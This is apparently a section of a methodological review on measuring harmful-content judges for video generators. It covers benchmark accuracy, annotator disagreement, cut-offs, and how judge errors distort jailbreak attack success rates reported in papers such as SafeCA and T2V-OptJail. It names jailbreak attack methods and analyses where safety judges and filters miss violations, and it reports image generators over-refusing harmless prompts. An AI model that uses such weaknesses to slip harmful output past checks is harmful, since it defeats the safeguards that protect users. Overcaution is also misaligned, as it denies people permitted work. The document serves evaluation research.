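The same version of GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 89.9% on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, and 95.9% on XD-Violence, but only 69.1% on FVC, a collection of verified and debunked user videos. The two high scores are for violence and crime in real footage, and the model had trained on data from both datasets. These scores are therefore weak evidence that it would reach 90% on generated clips across a whole content policy.

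Zhu and colleagues also tested a general model, Qwen3-Omni, which scored 0% on UCF-Crime and 0.3% on XD-Violence. These scores probably reflect the instructions rather than an inability to recognize any fight or explosion. The instructions asked whether a user's request was harmful, and a model without special training could reasonably answer that sharing a surveillance video is not a harmful request. GuardReasoner-Omni had been trained on thousands of examples that showed how to interpret the question. A fair comparison between a guard model and a general one requires giving the general model a question that fits the task.

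*HARMVIDEOBENCH* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested what general models understand about harmful video, using three multiple-choice questions about each of 1,379 real videos. One question was about visible or audible evidence, such as an assault or a slogan. Another was about the message the clip conveyed, such as mockery or praise of violence. The third required knowledge from outside the clip, for example that an ordinary-looking gesture is hateful in a particular community. Models received 12 frames and a transcript for each video. A model drafted the questions, and human annotators rewrote or rejected many of them.

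| | Evidence in the clip | Message of the clip | Knowledge from outside the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human annotators | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.3% | 63.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with task training | 93.5% | 83.0% | 64.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%. The best general models were close to people at recognising what a clip shows, but about 30 points behind when the harm depended on outside knowledge. Training a small model on the task brought it nearly level with the large ones, but it also fell short when outside knowledge was needed. If this carries over to generated video, judges should be most reliable for policies on nudity or gore and least reliable for those on hate and misinformation, which is roughly the pattern in SafeWatch-Bench.

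Wu and colleagues used only harmful videos, so their results don't include a false-positive rate. Their multiple-choice questions also indicate that the video contains something harmful. A judge has to detect harm without that hint, so it might do worse than these scores suggest.

### Developers' figures for their own filters

Developers sometimes publish lower error rates for their production filters. OpenAI's figures for violence and gore in Sora 2 correspond to a false-negative rate of 4.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.0%. Every model in the SafeLens comparison had a higher false-positive rate on generated clips.

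The comparison is unfair because OpenAI used its own prompts and policy, while the SafeLens test covered six kinds of violation and used another group's labels. Sora 2 is no longer available, so outside researchers can't send it their own prompts and label the results.

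## What happens when the material is borderline?

Material is borderline if careful people applying the same policy disagree about it, or if it lies close to the policy's line. A clip can be close to the line without causing disagreement. For example, if the rule allows three flashes per second, software can pass a clip with exactly three. In the preprint by Miao and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments correlated much better with volunteers' on borderline pornography than on disturbing content, where the answer depends more on the viewer.

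People may disagree about borderline material because the policy is vague, because they lack context, or because they read the same rule differently. Each cause has a different remedy, and a judge's low score on this material isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Vague rules, missing context and different readers

Suppose a policy prohibits "significant body exposure" and a generator produces a clip of swimmers in ordinary swimwear climbing out of a pool. The clip's content is clear, but the rule gives no way to decide whether swimwear counts. Adding a sentence that permits swimwear at pools and beaches would settle the case. The quoted phrase comes from *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), which bases its definitions on TikTok's Community Guidelines.

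Vague boundaries between categories also cause disagreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human annotators both marked 52 of Saffari and Pierri's videos as harmful, but they chose the same main category for only 15 of them. Accepting the annotators' second choice raised the number of matches to 28. Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content, so they would matter only to a study that counts violations of one targeted policy.

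Rewriting a policy helps only if the judge follows the new text. SafeWatch's average accuracy was 64.5% when Chen and colleagues exempted one subcategory of each policy, and 64.7% when they only shuffled and reworded the policies. GPT-4o scored 41.7% and 43.1%, respectively. These averages cover every subcategory, so they don't measure how well either model followed the exemptions.

Even a precise rule can't settle a case if the facts are missing. Nahin and colleagues give the example of a video of a person lying down who may be injured or asleep. A surgeon stitching a cut might be acceptable as medical education, and a politician promising free ice cream to every voter could be satire or misinformation, depending on how the clip is presented. A real upload usually comes with a caption, an account and a date, but in an attack study the only context may be a prompt written to get a violation.

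Fiction causes similar trouble. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for an illustrated tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks. Without the word "Minecraft", the request would seem to be about real sabotage. A judge that works only from the frames has to recognise the game by its graphics.

Saffari and Pierri's results suggest that context helps a judge. Gemini's kappa with the human labels was 0.17 with only a video's caption and speech transcript, 0.38 with the full video but no caption, and 0.42 with eight frames, the caption and the transcript. The last two figures are too close to rank with confidence on 300 videos, but eight frames with text did about as well as the full video without a caption.

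Researchers can fix the context for generated clips in advance, for example by telling the judge and the annotators to treat every clip as an unlabelled post that the general public might see. Everyone will then be answering the same question, although they still won't know what a clip is for, and a generated clip may have no purpose at all.

Some disagreement remains even when the rule is clear and no information is missing. Saffari and Pierri's definitions cover disturbing content that "could cause viewers emotional distress". One person may find a clip of a clown staring silently into the camera upsetting, while another finds it dull. Both have seen the same clip and understood the rule, so more explanation may not make them agree.

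A small experiment can help separate these causes. Researchers can collect the videos annotators disagreed on, clarify the rule, and ask new annotators to label them. They can then repeat the labeling with added context. Any disagreement that remains after both changes probably comes from the annotators themselves.

### Raters from thirty demographic groups

The best evidence on how different people see the same generated material comes from still images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present DIVE, a dataset of ratings of 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images twice on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found the image and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

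Agreement between raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The images came from a public collection in which participants had submitted each one as unsafe and five raters trained in safety policy had then labelled it. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which these earlier opinions were most evenly split, which partly explains the low agreement. Raters would presumably agree more on a random sample of generated images.

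Differences between demographic groups were real but small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. Most of the disagreement must therefore be within groups. Recruiting every annotator from one group would not make them agree, although young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with everyone else.

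Small differences can still change a study's results. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a common procedure in which five people rate an image and their average score determines whether it counts as unsafe. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else. In the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that the other panels usually passed, or 5% to 6% of the category's 450 images. A research team that recruits its annotators from one university department could easily miss a similar share.

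DIVE measures how harmful people find images, not whether the images violate a written policy. A person can find an image offensive and still accept that the policy permits it. But people and tools meant to apply policies also disagreed about these images. Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority vote of trained policy raters with the outputs of two guard models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three classified 51% of the images as safe and 9% as unsafe, and they disagreed on the other 40%.

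Asking a model to imitate different people is a poor substitute for recruiting them. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate the images, and its scores barely correlated with people's (0.024). Telling it which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to about 0.23, still low. A larger model might do better, but they tested only this one.

### Why human disagreement limits a judge's score

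Suppose a test set has 100 videos. Everyone agrees on 75 of them. On each of the other 25, 60% of potential annotators would choose one verdict and 40% would choose the other. The best possible judge always gives the verdict that most people favour.

If one randomly chosen annotator supplies the labels, this judge will match all 75 clear videos and about 15 of the 25 borderline ones, for an agreement of 90%. With a majority vote of five annotators, it will match about 17 of the borderline videos, for 92%. With 25 annotators per video, agreement rises to 96%. The same judge scores higher only because chance affects the labels less.

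A measured agreement of 85% in the five-annotator test would therefore be seven points below the attainable maximum of 92%. An agreement of 99% would be suspicious, because it might mean that the annotators had seen the judge's verdicts or that the researchers had removed the difficult videos.

### What the TikTok audit found

Saffari and Pierri's audit shows how hard it is to work out this limit from real data. They created TikTok accounts for imaginary users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, and collected the videos that TikTok served them. In each country, two native speakers labelled 100 videos, for a total of 300. The results aren't specific to generated video, but the task resembles a judge's because the annotators and the models had to apply a written policy with 13 categories.

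The two annotators gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 80.3% of videos, with a kappa of 0.54. They settled the 59 disagreements together, and the agreed verdicts became the reference labels. Gemini with eight frames and text was the best judge tested.

| | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two annotators | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Kappa between Gemini and the final labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
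| Interval for Gemini's kappa | 0.03–0.52 | 0.29–0.63 | 0.16–0.54 |
| Gemini's kappa ÷ annotators' kappa | 69% | 71% | 74% |
| Approximate share of harmful videos | 20% | 50% | 33% |

Saffari and Pierri treat the annotators' kappa as a ceiling, reasoning that a model can't agree with the consensus more than the annotators agree with each other. Gemini reached about 70% of this ceiling in every country. They conclude that it scored low on French content mainly because the labels were less reliable, not because it is particularly weak in French.

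The ratio is a useful reminder to read the two kappas together, but the annotators' kappa isn't a true ceiling on Gemini's. It measures agreement between two individuals before their discussion, while Gemini's measures agreement between the model and the labels produced by that discussion. If the discussion corrected the annotators' mistakes, a good judge could agree with the final labels more often than the annotators had agreed with each other.

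The published counts allow a better comparison between Gemini and the annotators. In each of the 59 disagreements, the final label matched one annotator's verdict and not the other's. Assuming the discussion changed no other verdicts, the average annotator matched the final labels on about 90% of videos (a kappa of about 0.77), while Gemini matched them on 75%. The annotators' agreement is inflated because they helped decide the labels, so a fair human benchmark is probably lower than 0.77. A third annotator who took no part in the discussion would provide one.

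The French annotators may not have been less reliable either. Kappa tends to fall when one kind of video dominates, as Saffari and Pierri acknowledge, and only about a fifth of the French videos were harmful. If the annotators flagged videos at about the same rate as the final labels, their kappas correspond to raw agreement of 81% in France, 83% in Italy and 77% in Sweden. The similar ratios could mean that the low share of harmful videos lowered both kappas in France.

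The sample is also too small to show that the ratio is constant. Dividing the ends of Gemini's French interval by the annotators' kappa of 0.42 gives a range of 7% to 124%, even before allowing for uncertainty in that kappa.

Gemini missed 48 of the 100 harmful videos for which it gave a usable answer, and wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 acceptable ones. It therefore judged 26% of the videos harmful, compared with 34% according to the labels. Random human disagreement about labels can lower a judge's agreement score, but this gap suggests that Gemini also applied a more lenient standard than the annotators.

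Human annotators can agree closely. The trained experts who labelled generated audio-visual clips for Jiang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.933. A researcher who finds a kappa near 0.5 should check the policy and the annotators' training before concluding that the material is ambiguous.

### Acceptable look-alikes

Some acceptable videos resemble violations, but people mostly agree that they are acceptable, so errors on them usually come from a flaw in the judge. SafeWatch-Bench includes such videos, which Chen and colleagues call "hard benign" examples. For the sexual content category, they searched TikTok and YouTube with related keywords and collected videos of people dancing or wearing little clothing. A judge that relies on the amount of visible skin would flag many of these.

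Chen and colleagues assumed these videos were acceptable because people moderate the platforms they came from. But Saffari and Pierri's annotators called about a third of their TikTok videos harmful, in a sample drawn partly from keyword searches. Their policy aimed to protect minors, so it was probably stricter than SafeWatch-Bench's. Even so, some of the "hard benign" videos may break SafeWatch-Bench's own policy, and a judge that flags them would be wrongly marked as giving a false positive.

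Look-alikes can also make a judge miss violations. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an editing model to change only the feature of real unsafe images that broke the policy, such as an insulting gesture. After checking the results by hand, they had 1,510 pairs of nearly identical images, one unsafe and one safe. They gave several vision-language models the policy and asked them to judge each image.

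GPT-4o caught only 39.2% of the unsafe images in the pairs. Its precision of 75.0% implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. It did better on both counts on the ordinary image collection the pairs came from, where it caught 46.2% and wrongly flagged about 10%. Across the models, the most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe. Changing the threshold didn't remove the difficulty for the open models that Helbling and colleagues examined.

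Researchers traced part of the problem to how the models represent images. LLaVA 1.5 was more likely to make errors on pairs of images with more similar embeddings, the numbers that represent each image. If an insulting gesture and a friendly wave have almost the same embedding, clearer instructions may not help much. Video could make the two easier to tell apart if their movements differ and the sampled frames capture the difference.

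Cheng and colleagues studied a related problem in image generators, which often refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. They wrote 4,600 such prompts and tested five versions of commercial and open generators on a sample. Of the prompts about individual privacy, DALL-E 3 refused 88.0% through ChatGPT but only 7.5% through its API. Generators that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898).

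These refusal rates measure safety filters and are weak evidence about judges. But Cheng and colleagues also had a panel of three vision-language models judge the resulting images by majority vote. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused none of the individual privacy prompts, and the panel flagged 4.5% of its images. If every image was acceptable, the panel's false-positive rate in that category was 4.5%, and if some were real violations, the rate was lower. A panel of judges can therefore be much less sensitive to alarming words than a product's filter, at least on this kind of content.

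Measuring false alarms takes a large sample of acceptable videos. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested guards that can interrupt a video during generation. On 225 harmless videos, one false alarm is a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 2.47%. A rate of 16.0%, or 36 false alarms, is clearly worse, but the sample is too small to distinguish guards whose rates differ by less than about two points. A study with 30 acceptable look-alikes would be far less precise.

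### How the cut-off changes the reported rate

Borderline videos matter most when a study turns scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 videos from each of two generators a score between 0% and 100%. Generator A has 25 borderline videos, scoring from 40% to just under 60%, and generator B has five. If a video needs at least 40% to pass, 40 of A's videos pass and 30 of B's. With a cutoff of 50%, 27 pass from each generator. With a cutoff of 60%, 15 of A's pass and 25 of B's.

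| A video counts as a violation if it scores at least | Rate for generator A | Rate for generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% |

Generator A's violation rate falls from 40% to 15% as the cut-off rises, although the videos and scores stay the same. Generator A looks worse at the lowest cut-off, the two generators tie at the middle one, and generator B looks worse at the highest. A paper that reported only the 50% cut-off would not show that most of B's violations are clear while almost half of A's are borderline.

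The wording of the cut-off can matter as much as the number. The template from Miao and colleagues scores in 20-point steps, so A's 12 higher-scoring borderline videos might all get exactly 60%. Counting scores of "at least 60%" would then give a rate of 27%, while counting scores "above 60%" would give 15%.

A judge can give a middle score to a video that people agree on. A score of 50% might mean that the violation is mild, that the image is unclear or that the judge can't interpret the policy. Researchers can check by having several people label videos from each part of the scale. If people agree on most of the videos that score around 50%, a better cut-off could fix many of the errors. If people disagree on those videos, no cut-off will produce a rate that everyone accepts.

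### Majority vote, an "unclear" class or the spread of votes

Suppose five people label generator A's videos. All five agree that the 15 high-scoring videos are violations and the 60 low-scoring ones are acceptable. Of the borderline videos, 12 get three votes for "violation" and 13 get two.

| Way of reporting | Result for generator A |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 27% violations, 73% acceptable |
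| "Unclear" unless at least four people agree | 15% violations, 25% unclear, 60% acceptable |
| Spread of votes | 15 videos with five votes for "violation", 12 with three, 13 with two, 60 with none |

A majority vote gives each video one label, which makes it easy to calculate an attack success rate or a judge's false-positive rate. It also cancels out annotators' occasional mistakes, and it resembles moderation, where a company must eventually allow or remove a video. But a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. If 60% of potential annotators would call a video a violation, a new panel of five would vote that it isn't one about 32% of the time. The result also depends on who is on the panel, as the DIVE simulations showed.

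An "unclear" class keeps doubtful videos from being labelled as if they were certain. Annotators can also choose it themselves. Rastogi and colleagues offered an "Unsure" option for raters who lacked cultural knowledge or couldn't make out the image. But the study must still decide how to count these videos. Generator A's violation rate is 15% if its unclear videos count as acceptable, 40% if they count as violations, and 20% (15 out of 75) if they are left out. Leaving them out can also make a judge's test too easy, as may have happened in UnsafeBench. The batches that Chen and colleagues discarded from SafeWatch-Bench had taken their labelling models the most rounds of discussion.

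Annotators may also overuse "unclear" to avoid hard decisions. Saffari and Pierri avoided this by requiring annotators to choose harmful or not harmful and rate their confidence, with instructions to choose "low" whenever they hesitated. This records their doubt as well as a verdict. A judge's refusal to answer should have its own category, since it may be unrelated to ambiguity. In Saffari and Pierri's larger sample, Gemini's safety system blocked about 1.1% of the videos. Among the videos found through keyword searches, it blocked nudity most often.

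Reporting the spread of votes preserves the most information. Readers can apply their own standard, and researchers can test whether a judge's scores rise with the share of people who see a violation. The main objection is cost. Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50, which comes to more than $14,000 for 1,000 images. Using only two or three votes is much cheaper but makes the spread much less precise. Even with many votes, the spread doesn't determine whether a particular attempt succeeded, so researchers who need a single rate still have to choose a rule.

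For most attack studies, the majority vote is a reasonable basis for the main rate if the paper also reports how many videos had a close vote. This needs no extra labelling when several people have already labelled each video. Readers could then see, for example, that the vote was close on 25 of generator A's videos and only five of generator B's, even though both have a majority rate of 27%.

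## How do judge errors change a measured attack success rate?

The attack success rate that a judge reports depends on the true violation rate, as defined by the study's reference labels, and on the judge's recall and false-positive rate. Missed violations lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it. Which effect is larger depends on what share of the videos violate the policy, so the same judge can overstate the attack success rate on one set of videos and understate it on another.

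### When a judge overstates and when it understates

Let *p* be the true violation rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, and suppose for now that no filter blocks anything. Violating videos make up a share *p* of the total, and the judge flags *r* of them. Acceptable videos make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the judge wrongly flags *f* of those. The reported rate *q* is the sum:

*q* = *r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

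Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

*q* − *p* = *f*·(1 − *p*) − (1 − *r*)·*p*

On the right-hand side, false alarms come first and misses are subtracted from them. The two cancel at the break-even point:

*p* = *f* ÷ (*f* + 1 − *r*)

The judge overstates attack success rates below this break-even point and understates those above it. The judge in the earlier example had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its break-even point is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third.

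| True violation rate | Reported rate | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 |
| 20% | 22.0% | +2.0 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| 80% | 73.0% | −7.0 |
| 100% | 90.0% | −10.0 |

With this judge, the measured attack success rate will average between 5%, if the defence blocks every attack, and 90%, if every attack succeeds.

Testing more videos doesn't correct the bias caused by judge errors. With 1,000 videos, the 95% interval around a reported 13.5% runs from about 11.4% to 15.6%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. Ten times as many videos would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point that intervals and significance tests deal with sampling variation, not measurement bias.

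The error rates given in earlier sections lead to very different break-even points.

| Judge and material | Recall | False-positive rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher, text answers (Video-SafetyBench) | 99.3% | 46.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4V, hateful images (UnsafeBench) | 85.6% | 42.5% | 74.7% |
| Q16, hateful images (UnsafeBench) | 69.4% | 16.6% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TikTok videos | 52.0% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
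| HarmBench, text answers (Video-SafetyBench) | 57.0% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The keyword matcher would overstate almost any attack success rate, and HarmBench would understate almost any. None of these figures comes from generated video, so the table indicates how widely break-even points can vary but does not provide values for video judges.

### Why differences shrink

Most papers care less about a single rate than about a difference, such as the drop after adding a defence. If the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate in both conditions, the false alarms partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

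reported difference = (*r* − *f*) × true difference

For the judge with 90% recall and 5% false positives, the factor is 0.85. An attack that raises the true rate from 10% to 60% appears to raise it from 13.5% to 56%, so the measured increase is 42.5 points instead of 50. With the error rates that Gemini had on TikTok videos, the factor is about 0.39, and the measured increase would be about 20 points.

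As long as recall exceeds the false-positive rate, shrinking the difference between two conditions can't change their order. But it makes real differences harder to tell from chance and distorts relative reductions, especially at low rates. Suppose one defence leaves a true rate of 4% and a better one leaves 2%. With the judge in the example, the measured rates would be 8.4% and 6.7%. The better defence halves the number of violations, but the measured reduction would be 20%.

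### How two rates can swap places

The same judge can have different error rates for different attacks within a study. It may easily detect one attack's violations because they are blatant and fill the screen, but miss more of another's because they are brief or only implied. In the following example, this difference reverses the result.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 1,000 | 1,000 |
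| Violating videos | 300 | 240 |
| Judge's recall | 70% | 95% |
| Violations flagged | 210 | 228 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptable videos flagged | 35 | 38 |
| True violation rate | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Reported rate | 24.5% | 26.6% |

Attack A is ahead by six points in reality and behind by about two in the paper.

Here the recall differed, but a difference in the false-positive rate can have the same effect, and it matters most when violations are rare. A change in recall moves the reported rate in proportion to the true rate *p*, while a change in the false-positive rate moves it in proportion to 1 − *p*. At a true rate of 10%, an extra percentage point of false positives therefore shifts the reported rate nine times as much as a lost point of recall. Suppose one defence leaves a true rate of 8% and another leaves 10%, and the judge catches 90% of violations for both.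 If the judge wrongly flags 6% of acceptable videos under the better defence and 3% under the worse one, the reported rates are 12.7% and 11.7%, so the worse defence appears better.

A defence could also change the judge's errors by making violations fainter without removing them. If a defence halves the true rate from 60% to 30% but makes the remaining violations fainter, recall might fall from 90% to 70%. With the false positive rate still at 5%, the reported rate would drop from 56% to 24.5%. That is a cut of 56%, larger than the true cut of 50%, because the judge misses more of the remaining violations.

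Generators can trade places for the same reason, as Pika and Open-Sora did in the T2VSafetyBench preprint.

### Automated and human rates side by side

Some papers on attacks and defences report both an automated and a human attack success rate for the same conditions. Comparing the two shows whether the automated judge overstates or understates the rate, but not its recall or false positive rate. In *T2V-OptJail*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and human assessors score the results of 700 prompts on each of four generators, following the T2VSafetyBench procedure.

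| Generator | GPT-4o | People | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 67.1% | 68.7% | −1.6 |
| Pika | 55.9% | 57.6% | −1.7 |
| Luma | 43.0% | 46.7% | −3.7 |
| Kling | 37.9% | 36.1% | +1.8 |

The order is the same in both columns, but GPT-4o probably made different errors on the two generators' videos. The signs of the differences would fit a judge with a single pair of error rates and a break-even point around 40%, but the paper's results with two older prompt-writing methods don't fit that explanation. Across the three methods, GPT-4o's rate for Luma was always below the human rate, which was 11.1%, 37.9% or 46.7%. Its rate for Kling was always above the human rate, which was 6.1%, 26.7% or 36.1%. A judge with a single pair of error rates that overstated Kling's rate at 36.1% should also have overstated Luma's at 11.1%. Blocked prompts, which count as failures in both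 columns, may explain part of the pattern.

The direction of the error also varied with the type of content. On all four generators, GPT-4o's attack success rate was lower than the human rate for gore and disturbing content, and higher for coherent contextual risk (48% against 42% on average). T2VSafetyBench's own tests showed the same tendency. A study's overall bias therefore depends partly on its mix of categories.

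Larger differences between methods remained when GPT-4o did the judging. The new method beat the better of the two older ones by 7.0 to 10.0 points in the human counts, depending on the generator, and by 8.2 to 11.4 points in GPT-4o's.

The two rates were even closer in *TrajShield* (2026), a paper on a defence. With the defence in place, the automated and human rates were 15.64% and 16.18% for Pixverse, 16.00% and 15.73% for Veo, and 20.86% and 19.35% for Sora. Veo has the higher automated rate and Pixverse the higher human rate, but the differences are too small to mean much. *TrajShield* describes the two measures as highly consistent and concludes that the safety gains aren't confined to automated judgements.

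That conclusion is reasonable for these rates, but close totals are weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that missed half of all violations and wrongly flagged 12% of acceptable videos would have its break-even point at 19.35%, so it would match the human rate for Sora. If the true rate were 60%, the same judge would report 34.8%. A close match after a defence is applied therefore doesn't show that the judge is accurate at the much higher rates usually measured beforehand. In the *TrajShield* tests, people still judged 83.05% of attempts against Sora successful when a keyword blacklist was the only added protection.

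### SafeCA's comparison of five defences

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new defence, also called SafeCA, with four others. The defence works inside the generator, weakening unusual links between the words of a prompt and the picture. The main comparison uses prompts from T2VSafetyBench, and a further test covers the generator CogVideo.

| Defence | Main comparison, automated | Main comparison, human | CogVideo, automated | CogVideo, human |
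|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCA | 23.93% | 21.06% | 27.56% | 33.41% |
| T2VShield | 29.73% | 26.16% | 34.29% | 39.17% |
| SAFREE | 39.64% | 34.88% | 36.51% | 32.16% |
| VideoEraser | 43.25% | 38.06% | 31.14% | 29.11% |
| Keyword detection | 45.36% | 39.92% | 49.29% | 53.62% |

In the main comparison, the automated attack success rate is 2.9 to 5.4 points above the human one for every defence, and both rates rank the defences in the same order. On these figures alone, the judge appears a little too strict but ranks the defences correctly.

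It is hard to know what the two columns measure, though. The main text defines both as the proportion of jailbroken samples. It doesn't name the judge behind the automated rate, and it mentions GPT-4o only for a separate score of overall harmfulness. It also doesn't report the number of human labellers, their instructions or how often they disagreed.

Strangely, the human rate is 0.88 times the automated rate, to two decimal places, in all five rows of the main comparison. The same ratio holds for 20 of the 22 distinct pairs of rates that the paper reports outside its test across generators.

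A judge with fixed error rates can't produce this pattern, because if the automated rate always equals the true rate divided by 0.88, the formula for *q* requires a false-positive rate of zero and an impossible recall of 114%. The error rates would have to vary between defences by exactly the amount needed to keep the ratio constant. With perfect recall, for example, the judge would need to wrongly flag 3.6% of acceptable videos under SafeCA and 9.1% under keyword detection. Separate human labelling of a few hundred videos would also normally leave some scatter in the ratio. Without an account of the labelling, readers can't tell where the constant comes from. Multiplying every rate by the same number always preserves their order, so the human column adds almost no evidence that the ranking is right.

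On CogVideo, the judge's error varies between methods, and the human rates rank them differently from the automated rates. SafeCA has the lowest automated rate but only the third-lowest human rate, behind VideoEraser and SAFREE. The judge overstated VideoEraser's rate by 2.0 points and understated SafeCA's by almost six. Liang and colleagues write that their method keeps a consistent advantage in the human rate across the two open generators they tested, but this is true only of Open-Sora.

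Chance may have contributed. The benchmark sample had 280 prompts, and if people labelled one video for each, the 4.3-point difference between SafeCA and VideoEraser has a margin of error of nearly eight points. The human labels therefore probably don't establish which is better on CogVideo, while the automated rates appear to favour SafeCA.

*T2VShield* (2025), an earlier paper on one of the competing defences, found the opposite bias from SafeCA's main comparison, with automated attack success rates lower than human ones. On Open-Sora, the automated rate was 52.9% without the defence and 17.2% with it, while the human rates were 56.0% and 19.6%. Liang and colleagues also tested T2VShield on Open-Sora and report an automated rate of 29.5% and a human rate of 32.5% with the defence, both about 12 to 13 points higher than in the earlier paper. That difference is several times the gap between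 automated and human rates within either paper. Because the human rates differ between the papers as much as the automated ones do, the judge is unlikely to be the main cause. Differences in the prompts, the generator version or its settings are more likely causes.

### A different judge or a different definition

Two papers can also report different attack success rates because they use different judges or count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set a condition for each problem. "Conceptual coherence" requires the quantities behind the two rates to be worth comparing, and "measurement validity" requires each rate to be a sound measurement of its quantity. In their medical analogy, comparing three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one fails conceptual coherence, even if doctors count the survivors accurately.

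Changing the judge can change which attack looks more successful. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates on one generator for two baseline methods, DACA and SneakyPrompt. With Qwen-VL as the judge, the rates were 11.0% for DACA and 23.0% for SneakyPrompt. DACA had the higher rate with the other two judges, at 41.0% to 31.5% with LLaVA-Next and 16.5% to 10.0% with Gemma-3-VL. If all three judged the same videos, at least one was wrong about DACA's rate by 15 points or more, because their results for it span 30 points.

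Changing the definition of a successful attack can change the measured rate as much as judge errors can. When *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required the harmful event to persist as well as to appear and match the request, its method's success rate within five tries fell from 63.7% to 48.9%, and two older methods swapped places when ranked by success within ten tries.

The looser definition suits a policy that forbids even a glimpse of explicit material, and the stricter one suits a study of whether a generator can sustain a harmful scene. But a reader who compared 63.7% with a competitor's 48.9% might credit the attack with a 15-point lead that came entirely from the definition. A definition can also be precise without being useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a study could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", and the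 resulting rate would be exact but unrelated to safety.

### Blocked prompts

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead readers who don't know why attempts failed. A filter may have blocked the prompt, or the generator may have been unable to depict the request.

Blocked prompts also change the effect of the judge's errors. Only a returned video can cause a false alarm. If a share *b* of all prompts is blocked and the study counts those as failures, the formula becomes:

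*q* = *r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *b* − *p*)

Here *p* and *q* are shares of all prompts. Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and two services both have a true attack success rate of 25%. The measured rate is 26.3% for the service that blocks nothing and 23.8% for the one that blocks half of all prompts. If the heavily filtered service had a true rate of 26%, its measured rate would be 24.6%, so it would still look safer. A judge can therefore rank two services in the wrong order even when its error rates are identical on both.

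A study may test a generator with safety filters that are not part of it. Open-Sora has no built-in safety filter, so *T2V-OptJail* added one for prompts and another for finished frames. The 67.1% attack success rate it reports for Open-Sora therefore depends partly on those filters. The paper suggests that Luma and Kling had lower rates because their filtering was stricter. That is plausible, but confirming it would require counts of blocked prompts, because the rate also falls when a generator returns harmless videos.

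Fang and colleagues sorted every attempt into five outcomes: a blocked prompt, a harmless video, a harmful video that didn't match the request, a match that was too brief, and a full success. For one of the older methods, 84.0% of attempts produced a video without the intended harm and only 2.2% were full successes, even though the filter blocked no prompts. A reader who saw only the 2.2% would get the impression that the system was well protected.

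### Weak generators that look safe

A generator's settings may account for some harmless videos. Fang and colleagues set CogVideoX-5B to produce 17 frames, about two seconds of video, in 20 denoising steps, the passes that gradually turn noise into a picture. Ma and colleagues used 49 frames and 50 steps with their version of CogVideoX. Fewer steps usually produce a rougher picture, and two seconds leave little time for an event to unfold. The lower settings save computing time, but they could also lower the attack success rate without making the generator any safer.

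Ma and colleagues argue that a safety score means little if the generator can't follow the prompt, so they had another model score how well each video matched its prompt.

| Generator | Unsafety score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

Gen-3 Turbo looks safest, but it also has the lowest quality score. For violence it scored only 23.2, so many of its videos probably didn't show what the prompt described. Ma and colleagues attribute its safer results partly to a limited ability to follow instructions. They also credit the guardrails of commercial products in general, and the services behind Gen-3 Turbo and Kling rejected some inputs.

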